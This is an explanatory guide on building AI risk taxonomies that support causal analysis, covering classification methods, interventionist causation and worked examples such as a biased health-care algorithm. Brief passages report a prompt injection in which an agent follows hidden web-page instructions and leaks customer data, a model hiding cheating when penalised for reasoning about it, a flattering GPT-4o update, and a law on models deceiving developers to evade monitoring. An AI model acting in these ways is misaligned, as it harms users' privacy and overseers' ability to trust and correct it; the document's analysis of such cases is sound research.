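# How to design AI risk taxonomies that support causal analysis

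## What an AI risk taxonomy is, and what it means for one to be causal

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. It consists of a set of classes, such as "privacy" or "malicious use", and rules for deciding what goes into each. Companies can use the classes as a checklist before releasing a product, auditors can plan tests around them, and researchers use them to tag news reports of AI accidents. Most taxonomies only list what people worry about. Far fewer are causal, meaning they also help users work out what produced a harm and what would have stopped it.

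The word "taxonomy" has a narrower use in some fields, where writers keep it for classes that come out of data and say "typology" for classes that come out of theory. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, looked at 73 papers that proposed one or the other and found no link between the word an author chose and the way the author had built the classes. (In nearly a third of the papers the method was intuition.) Their own definition is strict. A taxonomy T is a set of n dimensions, each dimension Dᵢ has at least two characteristics Cᵢⱼ, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension:

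T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Many AI risk schemes would fail this test because one risk can belong to several of their classes. People writing about AI usually use "taxonomy" more loosely, to mean any set of classes with rules for what belongs in each, whether the classes were derived from theory or from cases.

### From source to harm

Suppose a gutter leaks onto the top outside step of a block of flats, and the water freezes overnight. In the morning a tenant treads on the ice, slips, falls and breaks a wrist.

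The ice is the **risk source**. *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies the term to anything that "alone or in combination" has the potential to give rise to risk. The ice is a source in combination with people using the step, since it can't hurt anyone if nobody walks there. The **mechanism** is the process that leads from the source to the accident. The tenant's shoe slips because the ice gives it too little friction, and the tenant loses balance. The fall is the **event**. Under ISO's definition, an event can also be something expected that doesn't happen, such as the caretaker salting the step in the morning. The **harm** is the broken wrist and the wages the tenant loses. ISO uses the broader term "consequence", which also covers good outcomes.

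Safety engineers define "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this definition to the most advanced AI systems. Risk in this sense is a judgement about the whole chain, from ice to wrist, rather than a stage in it. A list of "risks" therefore leaves unclear which part of the chain each entry names, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with AI risk taxonomies.

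The labels also depend on where the chain begins. ISO notes that an event can itself be a risk source, and that one event can have several causes and several consequences. A plumber would treat the leaking gutter as an event with its own causes, such as a cracked joint or a missed inspection, while the tenant would treat it as part of the source. Both views are valid, so two people classifying the same accident need to agree on a starting point first.

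AI harms go through the same stages. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) describes how a language model, a system trained to predict text, can leak private information. The source is private data in the training text. The mechanism is that the model learns to predict that text and reproduces pieces of it. The event is an answer that gives a stranger somebody's personal details, and the harm is that person's loss of privacy.

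Other writers use different words for these stages. Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a "hazard". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" comes from computer security and has a narrower meaning there. The meaning of "mechanism" also varies. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, use it for the concrete ways in which a risk surfaces. For example, they list accessibility barriers and lower quality of service under worse outcomes for protected groups. Those are closer to varieties of the harm than to processes that produce it, as "broken wrist" and "sprained ankle" would be in the example of the steps.

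### Four entries from different parts of the chain

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The four entries below are each a domain or subdomain in that scheme, and most people who follow the subject would accept each as an AI risk.

| Entry | What it names | Counterpart on the icy steps |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | An effect: false information reaches people, who may believe it | The fall and the broken wrist |
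| Lack of transparency | A condition: nobody can tell how the system arrived at its output | A dead lamp above the steps |
| Malicious use | An actor's intent: somebody uses the system in order to do harm | A neighbour who pours water on the step on purpose |
| Competitive dynamics | A background cause: rivalry pushes developers to release systems early | A landlord who cuts the caretaker's hours to keep rents below those next door |

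Suppose a company rushes to beat a rival and releases a text generator whose workings its engineers cannot inspect. A propagandist uses it to write false stories about an election, and voters believe them. This one case belongs under all four entries.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors & misuse". When they coded their database, they put each such risk in the single most relevant category. That was sensible, but it means the totals partly reflect which stage of the causal chain a coder noticed first. If "malicious use" grows from one year to the next, malicious use may have become more common, or coders may have started classifying risks by who caused them rather than by what resulted. Ranking the categories doesn't make sense either, because some are causes, such as competitive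 dynamics, and others are harms, such as misinformation.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the audit firm Eticas, make the same complaint from an auditor's perspective. Their example is a catalogue that lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. An auditor has to measure the outcomes, look for the mechanisms that produce them, and recommend changes to the underlying causes, but a flat list does not show which entries belong to which step. The group calls the confusion pervasive without counting how often it occurs, and it has a competing taxonomy to promote, but the MIT list supports its complaint.

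### What description is good for, and where it stops

A descriptive taxonomy is still useful for finding overlooked risks. Slattery and colleagues compared existing frameworks with their own 24 risk subdomains and found that the average framework covered eight. Only 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems. Anyone who used one of those frameworks as a checklist can now see which risks it left out.

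A taxonomy also helps people name risks precisely. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens, and people may argue about it without noticing that they mean different things. A taxonomy also makes it possible to count incidents by type. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents drawn from the news, tags each incident with one or more of the MIT domains, so a user can find and count all the fraud cases. None of these uses requires knowing what caused what.

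The caretaker of the flats, by contrast, has to choose whether to spend this winter's money on a new gutter, salt, a lamp or a handrail, and a count of wrist injuries doesn't help with that choice. The caretaker needs to know why the tenant fell, whether the tenant would have fallen even if the lamp had been working, and how many falls to expect next winter if the money is spent on salt. The last two questions are about situations nobody has observed. Answering them requires thinking about an **intervention**, an action that changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, so that whatever follows can be attributed to that factor.

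A taxonomy supports causal analysis when its classes identify factors on which somebody could intervene, at known places in the causal chain. Each class must define the cause without mentioning the harm and cover a single stage of the chain. Intervening on a class must mean making the same change for all its members, and the class needs a record of cases in which the cause was present but no harm followed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, where doctors distinguish diseases from symptoms, signs and treatments. "Fever" is a good class for deciding whom to see first but a poor one for choosing a drug, because two patients with the same temperature may have different infections.

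To be causal, a taxonomy must sort risks by their causes as well as describe those causes. The overview in Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy gives a "mechanism" and "types of harm" for each of six risk areas, which is more than most schemes offer, but the mechanisms do not determine which harms go in each area. The mechanism given for the sixth area is that language models underpin widely used applications that benefit some groups more than others. This may well explain growing inequality, but it does not explain the environmental damage from running the models, which is in the same area. That damage comes from the energy the computers use, so a policy that distributed the benefits evenly would not reduce it.

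The same paper also warns that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to its mitigation. For example, when a model leaks private details from its training data, the developer can remove them from the data. But the developer can also use a training method that limits what the model reveals about individual records, or restrict who has access to the finished model, and combining all three may work better. Likewise, although the gutter started the caretaker's problem, a handrail might still be the better use of money. Mapping the whole causal chain, and marking where somebody could break it, helps with that choice.

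### From Yampolskiy to 74 frameworks

The earliest well-known scheme, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), classifies how AI systems become dangerous. It sorts these pathways by stage, before or after deployment (the point at which a system goes into use), and by four kinds of cause: somebody made the system dangerous on purpose, somebody made a mistake, something in the environment interfered, or the system changed itself. For example, if hackers flip a sign in a medical system's objective so that the system maximises cancer cases, that belongs under "on purpose, after deployment". A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware belongs under "environment, after deployment".

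Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems could go in more than one cell, and placed each where it seemed most likely to occur. The grid also doesn't distinguish between outcomes. Every cell ends in "dangerous AI", a label that covers both a chatbot that swears and the end of humanity.

Language models shifted attention to harms. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) revised the previous year's DeepMind scheme in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. They had collected risks in workshops and filled the gaps from the literature. The result was 21 risks in six areas, each marked as already observed or only anticipated. Most of the areas are named after a kind of harm, such as discrimination or misinformation, but one is called "Malicious Uses", so the scheme already mixed an actor's intent with effects. Its stated goals were to map challenges for researchers, make the subject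 easier to discuss in public, and support responsible decisions by research organisations. The scheme suits the first two goals, which are descriptive.

The number of catalogued risks then grew fast. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, cites an early version of the MIT repository with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. By March 2026 Slattery and colleagues had 1,725 risks from 74 documents, all but five published after 2020. They found that some frameworks dealt with antecedents (how, when or why a risk arises) and others with outcomes, and that neither kind would fit inside the other, so they built two taxonomies. The first grew out of Yampolskiy's grid and sorts risks by the cause each document presents. The second grew out of the 2022 DeepMind scheme. The risks that most often failed to fit the DeepMind areas were safety failures and technical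 limitations, security weaknesses, and competition or failures of governance. The list above is mixed because the team expanded the scheme to include these risks, which added conditions and background causes to what had been mainly a list of harms.

In their introduction, they observe that most taxonomies in the field are "descriptive rather than explanatory", but they give no count. They use the definition of Nickerson and colleagues, who call a taxonomy explanatory if its dimensions help people understand the nature of the objects in it. This is a weaker requirement than being causal, because a taxonomy could meet it without showing what would happen if somebody intervened. The share of taxonomies fit for causal analysis is therefore probably smaller than their observation suggests.

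Some taxonomies still classify risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them by who or what is responsible, in order to find points for intervention, though it says to expect overlap between the classes. But *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that many general-purpose taxonomies grew out of the need to annotate incidents. That may partly explain why most taxonomies are descriptive, since incidents enter a database because of the harm, and the harm is what the annotator sees first.

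There are three ways to build classes that cover both causes and harms without confusing the two. Facets are aspects of a case, such as source, event or harm, each with its own list of values, and every case is classified once under each facet. An axis is a facet whose values don't overlap and together cover every case, as "before deployment" and "after deployment" are supposed to. A cluster, or "polythetic" class, groups cases that share many features, even if no single feature is common to all of them.

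## Starting from the users and the decisions they face

A designer has to settle who will use a taxonomy, and for which decision, before choosing any classes. Suppose a tenant breaks a wrist on the icy steps of a block of flats. The tenant's lawyer would sort last winter's falls by whose job it was to prevent them, the building's insurer by what they cost, and the caretaker by what would have stopped them. Each scheme suits the person who made it but would frustrate the other two.

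People use AI risk taxonomies for five purposes: to find risks they have overlooked, to count how often something happens, to attribute a harm to its causes or to whoever must answer for it, to predict how often it will happen, and to intervene to prevent it. Finding and counting need little more than clear labels. Attributing, predicting and intervening need a record of at least some stages of the causal chain.

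### Six users

A regulator has to decide which companies must do what, and by when. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares how recent laws do this. Under the EU AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. This rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A taxonomy made up only of harms would have no category for such an incident.

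European rules on the most powerful models cover earlier steps in the causal chain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess four named risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and to examine sources of risk, such as a model's tendency to hallucinate (make things up).

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can browse the web and send email. The agent reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it sends a customer's private data to a stranger. Security researchers call this kind of attack a "prompt injection". As Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the developer could clean the agent's inputs more thoroughly, block it from websites known to contain such text, or do both. To choose, the developer needs to know what the agent read,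 why it followed the instructions, and what it then did, and filing the case under "privacy" doesn't provide that information.

An investigator of the same leak has to decide which causes to record. Ezell and colleagues arrange them in a chain. System factors, such as weak input checks, and contextual factors, such as the malicious page, lead to cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads its task or picks the wrong action. Several causes may combine. For example, GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, and OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. An incident form with room for only one cause could not have recorded that combination.

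Some flaws could count as either system or context, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting each one in whichever category best helps people find a fix. This is good advice for a single investigation, but two investigators who follow it may classify the same flaw differently, which would make counts of flaws in each category unreliable.

An auditor decides whether a system passes. For a hiring tool, this means testing whether it turns down qualified women more often than qualified men, and checking that the company hasn't overlooked some other risk. If the tool fails, the company will want to know what to fix, so the auditor needs a taxonomy that covers mechanisms and sources as well as harms.

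A quantitative risk modeller estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commit to making these estimates for each large-scale risk and to deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Counting the same incident in two classes can inflate the estimates. If a company records 100 leaks under "privacy" and also files 40 of them under "cyberattack", adding up the classes gives 140 leaks. The modeller also needs to know how often agents met a malicious page and did nothing wrong, because nobody can say how dangerous such a page is without that figure.

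Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have to choose which problem to work on, and visible failures can mislead them. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat can lead it to hide its bad behaviour. A class for "models that write about cheating" would shrink under such a penalty while the cheating continued. Researchers therefore need classes for the causes of the cheating. Some classes must also cover systems nobody has built yet, so past incidents can't supply them all.

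| User | Decision | Kind of question | What the taxonomy must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which companies must report or assess what, and how fast | Attributing (responsibility) | Event and harm; also source, where duties apply before any harm |
| Developer | Which safeguard to build | Intervening | Source, mechanism and event |
| Incident investigator | Which causes to name for one incident | Attributing (cause) | All four stages, with room for several sources per event |
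| Auditor | Whether a system passes, and what its maker must fix | Finding and counting | Source, mechanism and harm |
| Risk modeller | What likelihood and severity to put on a risk | Predicting | All four stages without double entries, plus cases where the source led to no harm |
| Alignment researcher | Which problem to work on | Intervening, often on future systems | Source and mechanism, separately from the event that reveals them |

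Anyone judging a taxonomy can find its intended user in the table and check whether the taxonomy records what that user needs. Of the six users, only the regulator doesn't need information about mechanisms.

One taxonomy will rarely suit all its users. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classifications shape institutions, describe a health insurance company's billing codes. Doctors wanted very fine categories so that they could charge for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff wanted coarse ones. Sidhu and colleagues see little problem with such differences. Somebody has to reconcile legal definitions because they set obligations, but several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several, though nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole database.

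### From a purpose to a set of classes

Nickerson and colleagues offer a seven-step method for getting from a purpose to a taxonomy. The builder first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the most general characteristic, from which all the others must follow logically. This choice is based on the taxonomy's purpose, which in turn comes from its users. For example, a taxonomy for computer buyers who care about processing power would classify computers by processor and memory, while one for buyers who care about what they can do with the machine would classify them by interface and how many programs they can run at once.

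For the developer in the table, the meta-characteristic might be "what somebody could change to prevent the harm". The number of victims doesn't follow from that, so the taxonomy leaves it out, even if a regulator would want it. Nickerson and colleagues admit that the meta-characteristic sometimes becomes clear only halfway through developing the taxonomy.

The second step is to decide when to stop, and the third is to choose between two routes. A builder with plenty of data but little understanding of the field should start from cases. One who understands the field but has few data should start from concepts. (A builder with neither should go away and study the subject.) Each route takes up the next three steps:

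- **From cases:** pick a set of objects, look for characteristics that some share and others lack, and group those characteristics into dimensions.
- **From concepts:** think up the dimensions first, check whether real objects show each characteristic, and then draw up or revise the taxonomy.

In the seventh step the builder checks the stopping conditions and, if the taxonomy fails any, goes back to choose a route again.

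Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions, in addition to the rule that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. Several require that the taxonomy has stopped changing, for example that the last round added, merged or split nothing. Another is awkward for AI risks because it requires every characteristic to have at least one object under it. If the objects are recorded incidents, the builder would have to remove any class for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. To keep such a class, the builder can classify scenarios instead of incidents, or drop the condition, since the method lets builders choose which conditions to apply.

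The taxonomy should also meet five subjective conditions by being concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Being explanatory is a weaker requirement than being causal, and the paper's demonstration shows how easily a taxonomy can meet it. The demonstration starts with three uses of a mobile phone, which are voice calls, messaging and television. It classifies them on two dimensions, whether they happen in real time and whether information flows one way or both ways. Nickerson and colleagues already judged this first draft explanatory, but they doubted that it was robust and did another iteration.

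The method doesn't consider where objects come from, which Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "phenetic, not cladistic". In biology, phenetic classification groups organisms by similarity, and cladistic classification groups them by descent. Classifying by body shape would put dolphins with sharks, even though dolphins are more closely related to cows.

AI incidents can also look alike from outside but have different origins and need different remedies. One chatbot might reveal a customer's address because it learned the address from its training data, and another because an attacker tricked it into opening the company's files. A builder could follow all seven steps, meet every condition and still put both incidents in one class. To separate them, the builder needs a meta-characteristic that concerns origins, which the method doesn't require.

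Authors who use the method don't always apply it with care, either. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) examined 164 articles from information systems research, 160 of which built a taxonomy. (Muntermann also co-wrote the original method.) Of the 160, 77% used the method, but this is a poor guide to its popularity because the team found most of the articles by searching for papers that cite it. Only 53% stated a clear meta-characteristic, 48% gave their stopping conditions, and 22% reported all seven things the team looked for. About a third of the 164 articles evaluated a taxonomy, most often by applying it to some real examples.

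These articles, which aren't about AI risk, come from a field with an established method, yet a reader often can't tell what principle their classes are based on. Kundisch and colleagues propose a longer process in which the builder specifies the phenomenon, the users and the purpose before choosing the meta-characteristic. They also recommend at least one round by each route. If testing shows that the taxonomy suits only some of its intended users, the builder reconsiders who those users are.

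### When a plain list is the better choice

Some purposes don't require a causal taxonomy. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what people can do about it. They believe that there is no obvious best way to arrange such a list, and that its completeness matters more than its organisation. They don't test this, but it fits the catalogue's use as a checklist at the stage of safety engineering when a team tries to make sure it has missed nothing. Completeness matters more for that use because a reader can still spot an entry in the wrong chapter, but better organisation won't make up for a missing one.

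The argument applies to finding entries, but it is weaker when the team has to choose a safeguard. Gipiškis and colleagues seem to agree, since they label every entry as either a risk source or a measure, and their appendix sketches a taxonomy that separates sources from harms.

The public has a different reason to want plain categories. If a bank's software rejects someone's loan application, that person knows about the refusal and may suspect discrimination, but can't know whether the fault lay in the training data or in how the bank used the score. Asked for the cause on a form, they would guess or leave it blank. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from those affected. A study they cite found that even in cloud services for generative AI, where engineers have automatic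 monitors, people reported 38.3% of incidents.

The EU's reporting deadlines make sense for the same reason. Two days after a power cut, a company knows that the power went off but may not know why. Sorting incidents by harm first loses nothing as long as someone adds the causes once an investigator has established them.

### Whose problems get a category

Choosing the users also determines whose point of view the classes will express. Bowker and Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They think designers can't avoid this, but they regard it as an ethical choice. One of their examples is the international classification of causes of death, which by 1930 treated starvation as a misfortune if the victim was an adult and as homicide if the victim was a child. The physical cause is the same in both cases, but classifying a death as homicide implies that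 someone is to blame.

Categories for AI incidents can also imply who is to blame. If an investigator files the leak from the company's agent under "malicious use", the label implies that the attacker is at fault, whereas "inadequate input checks" implies that the developer is. Both labels are true, so a scheme that allows only one makes the investigator assign blame before the investigation starts. Recording the attacker's intent and the developer's omission separately avoids that.

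Leaving out a category also has consequences. Hospitals used to include nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse complained to Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!" Nursing researchers in Iowa responded with a classification of 336 things nurses do, from giving epidural painkillers to helping patients cough. Bowker, Star and Spasser explain in *Classifying Nursing Work* that nobody can evaluate or reward work that the hospital's information systems leave out. But managers could also use the list to watch nurses more closely or to hand the "unskilled" tasks to cheaper staff, so the Iowa team left the smaller steps within each task loosely defined.

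Bowker and colleagues also point out that a critic needs records to show that a classification has overlooked something, but the records contain only what the classification had room for. For example, an AI incident database with no class for harm to the people who label training data will hold few such cases, and its owners may take the low number as proof that they don't need the class. Including a free-text account alongside the codes lets them check whether they do, provided somebody reads it.

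## What makes a category fit for causal analysis

Whether a category can support causal analysis depends on what "cause" means. The interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, suits taxonomy builders because it ties causes to actions: X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" means that somebody set the reading instead of observing it:

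P(storm | low reading) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)

Not every action counts as an intervention. Suppose the caretaker of the flats salts the top step to find out whether ice causes falls. The test works only under four conditions:

- The salt alone decides whether the step is icy. If a thaw sets in that morning, the weather may deserve the credit.
- The salt doesn't prevent falls by another route. Tenants who see the white grains might walk more carefully, and would then fall less even if the ice stayed.
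- Nothing that affects falls also decides when the caretaker salts. If the caretaker salts only on Sundays, when few people go out, falls will drop for that reason.
- The other causes of falls stay as they were. Mending the lamp on the same morning would spoil the comparison.

The effect of the ice is then the difference between the number of falls with ice and the number without it, in otherwise identical circumstances.

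The intervention doesn't have to be possible in practice. The moon's pull causes the tides although no one can move the moon, because we can use physics to reliably predict what would happen if someone did. A taxonomy can therefore include risk sources that nobody yet knows how to remove. Omissions can be causes too. A gardener who doesn't water a plant causes its death, since watering would have kept it alive. Under some rival accounts, this isn't causation because no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. The interventionist account is the useful one for AI because many risk sources are things somebody left out, such as a filter or a human review.

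The account can't explain causation in non-causal terms, because "intervention" is itself a causal idea. This troubles some philosophers, but a taxonomy builder only needs to know what changing a factor would mean and what difference it would make. Four checks on a category follow from these two requirements.

### Define the cause without the harm

Suppose a caretaker keeps a tally of "treacherous ice", defined as ice on which somebody has slipped. Treacherous ice will correlate perfectly with falls, but the correlation is useless for causal analysis because the definition guarantees it.

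Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that if two variables are logically related, the effect of one on the other is undefined. For example, calling ice "treacherous" already implies that it tends to cause falls, so no one can make ice treacherous and then test whether falls follow. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes variables as unrelated when someone could set each to any value regardless of the other's value. A taxonomy builder can test a category by trying to describe a case in which the cause is present and the harm is absent, and the category fails if that description contradicts itself.

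"Inadequate safeguards" is often a poor category for causal analysis because the label can depend on whether harm has occurred. After an AI agent leaks a customer's data, an investigator may call its input checks inadequate because they didn't stop the leak. A competitor with identical checks would not get the same label if its agent had never encountered a malicious web page. "No filter on text from outside websites" describes the same weakness, but an investigator could apply it to both companies, even before the leak. "Failure of oversight" has the same fault as "inadequate safeguards", and "nobody reviews the agent's emails before it sends them" could replace it.

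A category can still be fit for causal analysis if it mentions a harm that somebody intends. "Malicious use" qualifies because an attacker can try to do harm and fail, but it no longer qualifies if coders infer the malice from the damage.

### Keep each class to one stage

A category that covers two stages of the causal chain can look like a strong cause and still be little help in deciding what to do. Suppose a company runs 2,000 similar agents and gives a randomly chosen half of them a filter against hidden instructions. Half of the agents that follow such instructions leak data, and no other agents do.

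| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Followed hidden instructions | 50 | 200 |
| Leaked data | 25 | 100 |

Suppose a taxonomy has a class called "insecure agents", which covers any agent that lacks a filter (a source) or has followed hidden instructions (an event). The class contains 1,050 agents and includes all 125 leaks, because no leak can happen without the event. But the company can only install the missing filters, and 2,000 agents with filters would still produce about 50 leaks. Treating the class as a cause would therefore overstate how many leaks the company could prevent by making agents secure.

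Separate classes for the two stages don't help if coders may choose only one of them. A filter works by stopping the agent from following hidden instructions, and it has no effect once the agent has followed them. An analyst who looks at the cases under "followed hidden instructions" will find that half of them leaked, with or without a filter, and may wrongly conclude that filters are useless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a cause's total effect from its direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the steps in between are held fixed. The filter's direct effect on leaks is zero, but its total effect is to prevent three-quarters of them. A company deciding whether to buy filters needs the total effect. To calculate it, the company has to record whether each agent had a filter and whether it leaked.

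### Make sure that one class means one change

A class can name a single stage, without mentioning the harm, and still lump together things that call for different actions. The standard example is cholesterol. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it, but total cholesterol adds the two together. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), put invented numbers on a simplified version:

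| HDL (protective) | LDL (harmful) | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In the imaginary population, the average risk is 48%. A doctor who tells patients to bring their total cholesterol to "medium" might cut that to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the diet. Among people whose total is already medium, the risk is 61%, but that figure averages two very different groups and doesn't predict the result of either diet. Spirtes and Scheines call an instruction like the doctor's an **ambiguous manipulation** because it sets the value of the merged variable without specifying the values of its parts.

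A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would test one diet and produce one number. It wouldn't show that another diet could reach the same total and give the opposite result. Spirtes and Scheines would accept either the whole range of results or "can't tell" as an answer, but they regard a single number as misleading.

"Biased data" is a similar mixture. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents under that heading. In 60, the developers chose the wrong target label, which is the answer a system learns to predict. For example, they might have trained a policing system on recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police were looking. In the other 40, the data left out some groups of people. Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of software that struggles to detect Black people's faces, probably because its developers trained it largely on white faces (*Nature* comment,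 included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

Assume that each remedy works perfectly on its own kind of case and does nothing for the other:

| What "fixing the data" means | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Choosing a better target label | 60 |
| Adding data on the missing groups | 40 |
| Both | 100 |

A regulator who orders companies to fix their data can't predict which of these numbers will result. Two companies could test the order and get different results that are both correct. The mistake is less dangerous than the one about cholesterol, because both remedies help, but it could still lead a company to spend its whole budget on new data when most of its incidents came from the label.

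Dong explains why holding other factors constant, a common statistical remedy for misleading comparisons, doesn't work here. Holding LDL constant while changing total cholesterol means changing HDL. In the same way, an analyst who holds the target label constant and varies the rest of "biased data" is studying missing groups, and has already split that category into its parts.

Disagreement about what a word means can also make a class ambiguous. Dong's example is race, which some people understand as biological and others as social, so they would disagree about what changing it involves. "Lack of transparency" is a milder case. Some people take it to mean that the company publishes no documentation, and others that nobody can trace how the model reached its answer. Publishing a manual would fix the missing documentation but wouldn't make the model's answers traceable.

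There are many kinds of wrong label and many ways to leave people out, so designers have to stop splitting categories at some point. Broad categories are easier to measure and reveal patterns across more cases, so Dong doesn't recommend always using the finest ones. A broad class is acceptable if its members respond to the same change in roughly the same way. A class can meet this condition even if its members share no single feature, provided the same mechanism operates in all of them.

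Whether a category is fit for causal analysis also depends on the harm. In a variation on their example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still has no definite effect on another disease that only HDL causes. Likewise, if both kinds of bias lead to lawsuits equally often, "biased data" might be a good enough category for predicting lawsuits but a bad one for preventing discrimination.

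### Record the cases where nothing went wrong

Suppose 60 of the 100 incidents in a database involved agents that could act without human approval. To judge whether requiring approval would prevent incidents, analysts would also need to know how common such agents are among all deployments, including those that caused no harm. An effect is the difference between what happens with a factor and without it, but an incident database contains only cases that ended badly, a problem researchers call **selection on the outcome**.

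If there were 10,000 deployments in total, the same 60 incidents could mean very different things:

| Deployments that needed no approval | Incident rate without approval | Incident rate with approval | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 in 2,000 (3%) | 40 in 8,000 (0.5%) | 6 |
| 60% | 60 in 6,000 (1%) | 40 in 4,000 (1%) | 1 |
| 90% | 60 in 9,000 (0.67%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 1/6 |

The risk ratio is the incident rate among agents with the factor, here the lack of required approval, divided by the rate among agents without it. In the middle row the ratio is 1, so agents that needed no approval were as likely to cause an incident as the others. In the last row they were one-sixth as likely to cause one, but they still account for most of the incidents.

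If p is the factor's share of incidents and q its share of all deployments, then:

risk ratio = (p / q) ÷ ((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The total numbers of incidents and deployments cancel out, so anyone running a database can estimate q from a representative sample of ordinary deployments instead of logging every harmless one. Estimating p is difficult if the incidents come from the news, because journalists may be more likely to report some kinds than others.

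Looking only at incidents can also make unrelated causes seem linked. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 agents have a weak password and 10% have no filter, that the two flaws occur independently, and that an agent leaks if it has at least one of them. Then 190 agents will leak: 90 with only a weak password, 90 with only a missing filter, and 10 with both. Among these, every agent with a strong password lacks a filter, but only one in ten of those with a weak password does. An analyst with no other data might conclude that having a weak password makes an agent less likely to lack a filter.

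Finding causes requires harmless cases, but they aren't sufficient. A risk ratio of 6 might arise because companies allow agents to act alone mainly in risky jobs, even if acting alone doesn't cause the harm. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factor that affects an outcome in two ways that exactly cancel out. For instance, a more capable agent might be harder to trick but have access to more data worth stealing. Establishing whether a factor causes harm requires an intervention or a good substitute for one.

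### A health-care algorithm as a real case

One of the clearest examples of such an intervention comes from Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019). In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, they studied a prediction algorithm, much simpler than today's language models, that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders can measure a disparity but only guess at its cause. This team had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, so they could test a suspected cause by changing it.

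The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs in the following year. Judged by cost, it treated Black and white patients similarly. At the median score, they went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively.

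But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Possible reasons include poorer access to care and mistrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

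The team then trained three new algorithms on the same patients in the same way, changing only the target label. They compared who ended up in the highest-risk group, at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target label | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

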